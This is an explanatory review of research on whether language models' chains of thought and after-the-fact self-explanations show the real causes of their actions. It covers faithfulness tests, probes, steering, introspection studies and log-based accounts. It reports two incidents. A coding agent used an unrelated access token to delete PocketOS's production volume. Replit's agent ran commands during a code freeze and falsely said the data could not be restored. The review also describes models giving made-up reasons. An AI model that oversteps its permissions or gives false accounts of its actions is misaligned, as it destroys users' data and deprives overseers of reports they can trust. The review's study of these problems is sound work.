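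- They paraphrased the beginning and let the model write the rest.
- They replaced the whole text with dots.

In the television example, researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model answered 28% of the algebra problems correctly without a chain of thought and 43% with one, but it scored 96% on the easiest science questions either way.

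Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit didn't seem to come from information hidden in the choice of words. Dots gave no benefit, which counts against the idea that extra computation was enough for this model. But Wang cites other work in which meaningless filler preserved much of the gain on some tasks.

Deleting a model's reasoning and falsifying it test different things. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both on five small models with four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the task was to spot anachronisms, incorrect reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. So the models rarely needed the reasoning, but could still follow it when it was wrong. The driving model Alpamayo-1.5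 behaved similarly. Its path hardly changed when its text was removed, but did change when the decision in the text was altered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next.

Deleting the reasoning can also give a misleading comparison between models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that removing the reasoning shifted answers less in the model that was more faithful by an independent criterion than in the other model tested.

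### Where in the text the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer at each cut. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the remaining text rechecked the answer without changing it. The study included only cases in which the reasoning had clearly improved the output, so the text before the jump did matter.

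They also changed some of the numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to harder problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because they deleted everything after the jump when they altered the earlier numbers, but kept the correct early part when they altered the later ones. When they altered half the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text had some effect on the answers.

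In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict its final answer partway through its chain of thought. They compared the probes with a second language model that could see only the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B well before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started out much less accurate and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning once the probes predicted an answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

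Expressions of doubt don't reliably show when a model's answer changes. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realizations almost only in responses where the probes also recorded large shifts, but the two did not consistently occur at the same moments. Scalena and colleagues found frequent hedging after the answer had settled. A phrase like "wait, let me check" may therefore show that a question was hard for the model without showing that the answer is still undecided.

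### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tried to predict the answer before the model had written any of its reasoning. They averaged the internal states that preceded "yes" answers and those that preceded "no" answers, and took the difference between the two averages:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

They then scored each new case by how closely the model's internal states pointed in the direction of w. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

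| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Prediction was easiest where writing helped least, which suggests that the model worked out many of the logic answers as it wrote.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same kind of early signal in two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that had to decide whether to call a tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with scores above 0.9 on two benchmarks. The models may not have decided by then, though, because some decisions are predictable from the request alone. For example, some requests came with no tools, so any reader could predict that the model wouldn't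 call one.

Both teams therefore also pushed the internal states along the direction they had found, a technique called steering. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the user must want to set the volume, and set it to 100. On one benchmark, the strongest steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the cases where it had otherwise refused to. For GLM-Z1-9B, the strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the benchmark and the direction. Steering along an unrelated direction changed none. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support the answer it had been steered towards.

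As in the choice-blindness experiments, the experimenters knew what had produced the choice, and the fluent reasons didn't mention it. But both teams kept steering while the model wrote. Their experiments therefore show that these internal directions can change a decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The steering may also have worked partly through the text, which researchers could test by giving the steered text to the unsteered model. Cox and colleagues also report that steering had little effect in a model trained to reason at length.

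### Whether the concepts in the text drive the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model uses the same concepts when it answers directly as when it reasons first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. They recorded which features were active at the answer in both conditions, removed the shared ones from the direct answer, and measured

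Δp = p(answer) − p(answer after removal).

Removing shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one condition. But the degree of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Some features that mattered to the answer had no counterpart in the words of the chain of thought.

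The method doesn't directly test whether a stated reason affected the answer. The researchers used only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so some of the shared features may represent that answer. A chain of thought with made-up reasons for the right answer could then score well. A better test would remove the feature for one concept that the text cites, such as the professor's opinion or a step in the chemistry, and check whether the answer changes.

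Other researchers use a model's internal states to detect unfaithful texts. VERITAS, the detector in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), averaged 75% accuracy across five sets of labelled texts from a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. A language model that judged the texts by reading them averaged about 57%. Both figures assume the labels were right.

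### Agents that need their reasoning

The best evidence that an agent's action can depend on its written reasoning comes from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of language-model agents that move files. The study used pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, and had the model write its reasoning for each. When the study swapped the two pieces of reasoning, the model's action mostly followed the reasoning and not the history it was given.

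In a harder version, the lock changed once before the decision, so the agent had to update what it had read at the start. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. The model apparently needed to write to keep track of the change.

Even here, the action may depend on the text without depending on the stated reason. Suppose an agent writes, "The report is locked, so I will move the notes." When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in only one pair. The agent seems to have followed the conclusion and plan that remained in the text. The stated reason may still be true, because the belief that the report was locked may have produced the plan while the agent was writing. Researchers could test that by changing the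 statement about the lock and letting the agent rewrite everything after it, as Lanham and colleagues did after inserting mistakes.

Whether a task needs written reasoning also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks studied, and Boppana and colleagues could predict answers to the recall questions earliest in the largest DeepSeek model. A test result showing that one agent follows its reasoning may therefore not hold for its successor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become less reliable for understanding its behaviour.

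## Reasons a language-model agent gives after it has acted

When someone asks a language-model agent why it did something, the agent writes a new text, which researchers call a self-explanation. Unlike reasoning written beforehand, this text cannot have influenced the action. The model generates it from the transcript, the question and any remaining traces of the decision in its internal states. If those traces contribute nothing, the explanation rests only on evidence an outsider could also find in the log.

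### Two agents that deleted a database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in staging, an environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to tell Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway later restored the data.

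Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing".

A similar case had occurred in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted live records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that it admitted running unauthorized commands and panicking when its queries returned nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking".

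The two agents made several kinds of statement, and records can confirm some of them much better than others.

| What the agent wrote | Relevant record | What the record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: nobody asked for a deletion | Chat transcript | Whether anyone asked |
| PocketOS: it didn't check the volume or read the documentation | List of the agent's tool calls | Whether it made such a call |
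| PocketOS: it broke a rule against destructive commands | The rule and the command | What each says, though people may read the rule differently |
| PocketOS: it wanted to "fix" the credential mismatch | Order of events | That the mismatch came first |
| PocketOS: "I guessed" that only staging would be affected | None | Nothing |
| Replit: it ran commands without permission | Commands and instructions | Whether it had permission |
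| Replit: it "panicked" at empty queries | Query results | That the queries returned nothing |
| Replit: restoring the data wouldn't work | An attempt to restore it | That the statement was false |

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the PocketOS command and the token. It is less clear whether the agent broke the rule it quoted. That rule prohibits destructive commands in git (a program that tracks changes to code), but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API (its interface for other programs). The agent therefore broke the rule only if it is read broadly. That reading is sensible, but the agent may have arrived at it only when Crane asked about the deletion.

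No record can confirm that the agent wrongly guessed the deletion would affect only staging. To make that guess, the model must have represented the difference between staging and production when it sent the command. Abdelwahab suggests that an agent often doesn't know this difference, or has a wrong model of it. If the agent never considered the difference, it made no guess about it. The command fits either explanation, as well as a third from the OECD's incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose AI-generated summary blames the misinterpretation of a routine task.

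The agent's confession also blames only its own conduct, leaving out causes that the records support better than the guess. The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and the command would have failed if the token had been limited to that. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used allowed none. Crane lists these failures in his own account. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* says that such a forceful confession would make the article's writer worry that the mistake was their own.

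In the Replit case, the question may have shaped the agent's answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained most of the confession, and language models tend to agree with their users, so the agent's agreement added little evidence. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but the agent's claim that the data couldn't be restored was wrong, since Lemkin recovered it himself.

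The agent's claim that it "panicked" could be partly true in a testable sense. An engineer could rerun the session many times in a copy of the system, with the queries returning data in half the runs and nothing in the other half. If the agent deleted the database mainly when the queries returned nothing, the empty results helped cause the deletion, whether or not anything like panic was involved.

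### What the model has to go on

Let h be the transcript, including the agent's commands and their results, and let q be the question. The model draws its explanation e from a probability distribution,

e ~ p(e | h, q).

The cause of the action can influence the explanation only through what the transcript records or what the network computes when processing it, because this formula has no separate term for the cause.

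An outsider can also read the transcript and knows the usual reasons for deleting a volume. The model may have an advantage because, as it writes, it can still use its internal states, including those it computed just before the delete command. These states depend on the model's weights and the text, so a fresh copy of the same model would compute the same states from the same transcript, but a different model would not.

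The model can easily lose this advantage when agent software shortens a long transcript or drops earlier reasoning from it, because the model then computes its states from the shortened version. Chance can also decide an action. Suppose the model assigned a 60% probability to deleting the volume and 40% to asking the user, and deletion was selected at random. The states may contain information about why deletion was more likely, but not a reason why it was selected.

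*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the optimistic view that a model interpreting itself can, with suitable prompting, use internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. The usual test compares the model with an outsider given the same external information. If both do equally well, the model's success is not evidence of special access, although its self-reports may still be true.

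### Schoolbook addition

In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, explained an addition differently from how it had computed it. Researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Together, the pathways produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

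Any model that has learned from arithmetic lessons could have written the same description, so it doesn't show that the model has special access to its own processing. The description justifies the answer 95 but is false as an account of how the model reached it. But the example concerns a method of calculation, and a model that can't accurately describe its methods could still correctly report which facts influenced a decision, just as a driver can know that she braked for a pedestrian without knowing how she recognized one.

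### Predicting oneself

Another approach is to ask models what they would do in a hypothetical situation and then put them in it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic paper, describes earlier work by Laine and colleagues that came close to asking for reasons. The models had to predict which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well, and all of them did only slightly better than chance.

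Binder and colleagues (2024) got a better result by training models to predict their own behaviour. They trained two models on examples of the first model's behaviour, and the first predicted that behaviour more accurately than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes this to suggest that the first model used internal information that its behaviour alone doesn't provide.

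Song and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. A woman may likewise predict her identical twin's choices better than a stranger could, even though she can't see into her twin's mind. When they accounted for similarity, they found no further advantage for self-prediction. They had also asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

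The Anthropic paper accepts part of this objection. It suggests that models do predict themselves better, because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but that these experiments don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. This seems right, and it limits what such predictions reveal about reasons. To predict that it will delete a volume, a model can work through the situation and report the action it arrives at, without identifying which feature of the situation would lead to that action.

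### Training models to report what drives their choices

To test reports of reasons directly, researchers need to know the reasons. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by creating them. They trained models to choose between options according to a score,

U = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where each a is an attribute of the option, such as the size of a flat, and each w is a randomly chosen weight. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, and trained them to report this more accurately.

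The design excludes some easy ways to report the weights accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that common sense about preferences can't reveal random weights. Models without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). The trained models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were in different conversations.

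Training may have given the models a fact about themselves, such as "I care a lot about size", which they later retrieved without monitoring any decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* says that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Whether a model retrieved the weight or observed it matters little to the truth of a general report, but it matters more when the model explains a particular decision. If a hint in the prompt determined the choice, a model that retrieved the fact about size would give the wrong reason, while one that based its report on the decision itself might give the right one.

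Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to take risks could describe themselves as risk-seeking. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) found that models needed fewer training examples to learn to explain themselves than to learn to explain other models. Similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained could account for some of this learning advantage.

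A direct comparison found evidence against models having privileged access to their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change under altered conditions. Each was trained separately on data about itself and data about the other. Training greatly improved their predictions, including on prompts from a source the training hadn't covered, but a model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own.

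This is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent's own testimony to have special value, but less so for anyone who only wants correct explanations. If training on counterfactual data improves predictions about an agent, a separate model could learn to make them without the agent explaining itself. Both models had only about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might still gain something from explaining themselves.

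*Can LLMs Introspect?* also tested whether success in such experiments requires access to internal processing. It used a linear probe trained on the numbers that represent the input words before the network's layers process them. The probe did as well as the model in the experiments the paper examined, so whatever information the model used was already available in the input.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes looking for computational structure that a model uses both to make a decision and to report on it. This would test the link between the report and the decision without relying on the report's content. Finding shared structure wouldn't be enough to show that the stated reason is true, since a model could use that structure to represent its choice and then make up a reason for it.

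### Reporting an internal state

Some experiments ask about things an outsider can't read off the page. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) used sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. If the network gives token i the score zᵢ, the software picks that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. A low T nearly always selects the highest-scoring token, and a high T often selects unlikely ones. The researchers had a model write a sentence and judge its own temperature, then asked other models to judge it from the same prompt and sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a finding that models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models.

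This may be a harsh test, because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores. The network's states don't store the setting, so a model can only infer it from the words that came out. A model might still have done better on its own sentences, since it could compare each word with the score it had given that word. If the reported result is right, models don't seem to use this information.

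Anthropic's introspection experiments changed models' internal states directly. In one, researchers recorded the pattern of activity that goes with text in capital letters and added it to a model's states while it processed an ordinary question. The best models sometimes reported noticing something unusual and named it, though in most trials they didn't. An outsider who read only the question couldn't have known about the added pattern, so a correct report is better evidence of privileged access than self-prediction is.

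*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a follow-up, argues that this introspective access doesn't depend on what the researchers inject. If so, a model could detect that its states are unusual without being able to identify the injected content. An agent with only this ability might correctly report that something had interfered with its decision but be wrong about what it was. Researchers can also check whether a model noticed a pattern they added much more easily than whether it knows which of many ordinary influences led to a deletion.

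### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence for self-explanations comes from an experiment that doesn't try to look inside the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
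2. The researchers find a similar patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer the first model actually gives.

If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, their measure is

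NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that an explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative NSG.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five models, including some of the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations from every tested model made these predictions more accurate on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. By subject, that share ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

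Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the same principle would have required it to continue.

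Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal like this could be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, and repeated runs of two other models suggested that randomness explained less than half of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer could have achieved an NSG of 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%.

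Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features relevant to the task. Concealed bias doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age had little effect. In the breast-cancer questions, misleading explanations were most common when radiation therapy changed, although the degree of malignancy had more influence on the models' answers.

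### Whether another model's explanation would do

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Family explained | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
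| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that outsiders can't obtain. The advantage is consistent but small, since other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain. If predictors are right about 70% of the time without an explanation, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG means only 0.5 to 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred.

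The advantage could also have other sources. Models that reason before answering can use their reasoning text when they explain, although this can't account for the result for Gemma 3, which doesn't reason this way. The replacement explanations came from different model families, so an explanation from a closely related model might have done just as well. The researchers also varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so some explanations could have influenced the answers they explained.

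The outsider in the comparison was also poorly informed, because the replacement came from a model that happened to give the same answer but hadn't studied the other model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* gave its outsider the same training data as the model itself, and the self-advantage disappeared. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly conflict, but the second is a fairer test of whether an outsider could know as much as the model itself.

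### Why a useful prediction can rest on a false reason

Suppose a model decides that patients have heart disease from their blood pressure alone, but always explains its answers by their age. In 100 similar cases, age and blood pressure point to the same answer 80 times, because both tend to be higher in the same patients. An observer who believes the explanation will predict 80 answers correctly. If she would otherwise have got 60 right, the NSG is

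(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 50%.

This is higher than the average for any of the 18 models, yet every explanation is false. An engineer could find this out by changing age while keeping blood pressure fixed, because the model's answer would never change. The salient red light predicted the driving agent's stops well for the same reason.

Mayne and colleagues chose cases from real data, in which features often vary together. They argue that changing one feature at a time can produce medically absurd patients and fails to test how features interact. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour on realistic cases. But cases in which age and blood pressure do not follow their usual pattern are the most informative for identifying a cause.

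An explanation can also help an observer predict an agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to the cause it names. If a model writes that a case was close, an observer may rightly expect a small change to reverse the answer, even if everything else in the explanation is wrong. A true explanation may have no predictive value if, for example, the agent says "I stopped because the light was red" to an observer who already expected it to stop at every red light.

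A high average therefore doesn't show that a particular explanation is true. In the PocketOS case, it might be useful to know that agents that write "I guessed" tend to make unchecked deletions again, but that wouldn't establish that this agent had guessed.

### Reports that change with the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), published a month after Mayne and colleagues' study, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Szeider reasons that a faithful report shouldn't change when only the wording around a task changes. He gave four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) an impossible task. They had to submit data that would pass a check, but the system rejected every submission, each time citing a new made-up requirement. With every action, the models had to describe their state and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7.

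The models could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state to baseline". It only returned a reassuring message. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A neutral tool that reported the system's status produced smaller drops, and none for Claude Opus 4.5.

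Szeider separated the tool's description from its message. The soothing description with a neutral message lowered ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the full version. In another variant, he told the models to rate only their progress on the task and ignore such language, but two of the four still lowered their ratings.

Part of the drop may come from when the models used the tool. Its description recommended it for moments of "elevated processing strain", so they probably used it when their ratings were unusually high, and such ratings tend to fall anyway. The neutral tool's description gave no such advice, so the comparison doesn't fully remove this effect. But models with the reset tool also gave lower ratings over the whole session, which is harder to explain by timing.

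It is also unclear whether a shifting report is false. A person may feel calmer after a deep breath even though her work is going no better. Szeider allows that the models might be accurately reporting an internal state that wording can change. His results show that the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going, but they show the ratings to be false only where he asked about progress alone, because progress hadn't changed.

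These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of statement. The models in Szeider's study reported states such as frustration, while those in Mayne and colleagues' study gave reasons for answers that depended on listed facts. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" is closer to a report of a state, so Szeider's results give more reason to doubt it than to doubt an explanation such as "because the patient has chest pain".

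To test an agent's reasons in a similar way, an engineer could save the transcript of a deletion and ask for an explanation several times, with some questions neutral and others accusatory, like Lemkin's. The action and its causes are the same each time, so if the agent says in one answer that it panicked and in another that it followed a careful plan, at least one answer is wrong. Answers that all agree may still share the same mistake, as repeated schoolbook explanations of addition probably would.

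### Accounts built from the log

Developers can have a program write an account from the record of an agent's actions instead of asking the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents such a program for agents that search the web, run code and use other tools. The program first breaks the user's request into separate requirements. For each step, a language model proposes what the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had, and must cite the log entries that support each proposal. Ordinary code rejects proposals without a valid citation. A language model then writes the account in prose and may use only the proposals that passed.

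For each requirement, the program records whether the agent acted as if it had settled the matter, whether its own notes or inputs supported this, and whether information from its tools did. If a user asks when a museum opened and the agent writes its final answer without having found a date, the program labels that requirement "ungrounded". If a search returned the date but the agent kept looking, the label is "missed external evidence".

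Vineis and colleagues used a program to produce reports on 548 runs by three kinds of agent. For 32 of these runs, a person reconstructed each step from the original log, and the program's reports matched 82% of the entries in the reconstruction. Reports that a language model wrote in a single attempt, using the same format, matched 6%. Any error in an entry counted against the whole entry, but this strict scoring alone can't explain so large a difference.

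The prose accounts also improved. In the human evaluation, all 32 of the full system's accounts were at least partly faithful to the log. When a language model summarized the raw log directly, 46% of its accounts were unfaithful. A second language model, used as a judge, often failed to detect poor quality. Of the direct summaries that both it and humans evaluated, it approved the overall quality of 83%, while the human evaluation approved 22%. The human evaluation covered only 12 questions, all requests for information, so the method may work less well for agents that change files or databases.

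For the PocketOS deletion, such a program could report that the agent hit a credential error, found a token and sent the command, and that no earlier step had checked which environment the volume belonged to. This would confirm the agent's statement that it hadn't checked. A log can also refute some reasons. If an agent says it followed a warning in the documentation, but the log shows it opened the documentation only after acting, the warning can't have been its reason unless the model already knew of it from training or another source.

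The method has more difficulty explaining why the agent acted. Vineis and colleagues infer from an agent's next action that it treated something as settled, but the agent may have moved on because it gave up or ran out of time. An account can therefore match every entry in the log and still give the wrong reason. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their system can explain only what the log contains.

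With a complete log, an engineer can test a reason by restarting the agent from a saved point in an isolated copy of the system and changing one thing. Suppose she restarts the PocketOS agent just before the command, and it deletes the volume in 14 of 20 runs. She then adds a line to its context saying that the volume also holds live data, and it does so in 1 of 20 runs. The missing information made a difference, which supports the agent's claim that it should have checked.

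She still wouldn't know whether the agent had guessed. An agent that wrongly assumed the volume held only test data could respond to the new line in the same way as one that never considered the question. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine the model's internal states just before the command for signs of that assumption. Neither Crane nor Railway could do this, because the model ran on computers where they couldn't access its weights.

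## What people take from an agent's explanation, and what each use requires

Crane couldn't look inside the model that deleted his database, and most people who read an agent's explanation can't look inside its model either. They also can't rerun the agent with one thing changed. They can compare the explanation with what they see and already believe. This comparison is often enough to catch a reason that contradicts the scene, but there is little evidence that it reveals whether a reason that fits the scene was the real one.

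### Explaining a car by its purposes

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied which explanations of driving people give and which they like. First, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above. The researchers told them where a blue car was going and asked four questions about each scene: what the car did, why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Half the participants read instructions that called the car self-driving.

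Then 382 other people each watched one of the scenes and rated 13 of the answers, excluding the plain descriptions. They rated answers about goals and answers about influences about equally for quality, and both slightly higher than answers about changes to the scene. The best predictor of an answer's quality rating was how much it seemed to address the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question had prompted it. This also best predicted whether raters thought the answer helped them judge when to trust the car. Whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one made no difference.

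People also mentioned purposes without being asked. Wording such as "in order to" or "to let" appeared in 38% of the plain descriptions.

A statement of purpose can sound natural even if the car's software contains no such goal, and the raters had no way to check whether it did. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that participants were explaining the behaviour they observed, not the logic of any driving system. They also leave open whether the explanations people preferred would help them predict the car's behaviour.

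The least popular answers, such as "if there were no pedestrians, the car would have sped up", are the easiest to test by intervention. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found such answers more satisfying and predicted a system's decisions better after reading them, but those systems were very simple, such as a rule for deciding whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. The wording of the 2025 question may also have lowered the ratings, because it asked for changes to the scene and not for an explanation, so some answers probably didn't read like explanations.

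### Whether people notice a false reason

In the most direct test with cars, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024, *What Did My Car Say?*) showed 232 people simulated drives in three versions, with the same driving but different explanations. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The first version accurately gave the pedestrian as the reason, the second gave a cyclist, and the third gave a cyclist and added that the car was merging right. The table gives average ratings out of 10, except in the second row.

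| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The lower confidence in the driving surprised Kaufman and colleagues, since the driving hadn't changed. But it seems reasonable, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have a fault that will matter on another road.

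Participants could easily spot these errors because they could see the pedestrian and compare all three versions of each scene. The experiment didn't test an explanation that fitted the scene but gave the wrong reason for braking, such as one that cited a visible pedestrian when the car had braked for a red light.

People are worse at spotting a false explanation when they have nothing to compare it with. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting headline suggestions from a language model. Some suggestions came with justifications that the model had been told to make false. When participants rated suggestions one at a time, they trusted these suggestions about as much as the others. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they put those with false justifications below those with ordinary ones, but above those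 with only a claim that the model had thought carefully. A user normally sees only one explanation, so the first result is probably closer to everyday use. But the study did not establish that the ordinary justifications were true, so it shows only that people missed deliberate falsehoods. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

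*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can identify causes within a chain of thought. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from two models' solutions to school arithmetic problems and recorded whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most common answer was right only 40% of the time.

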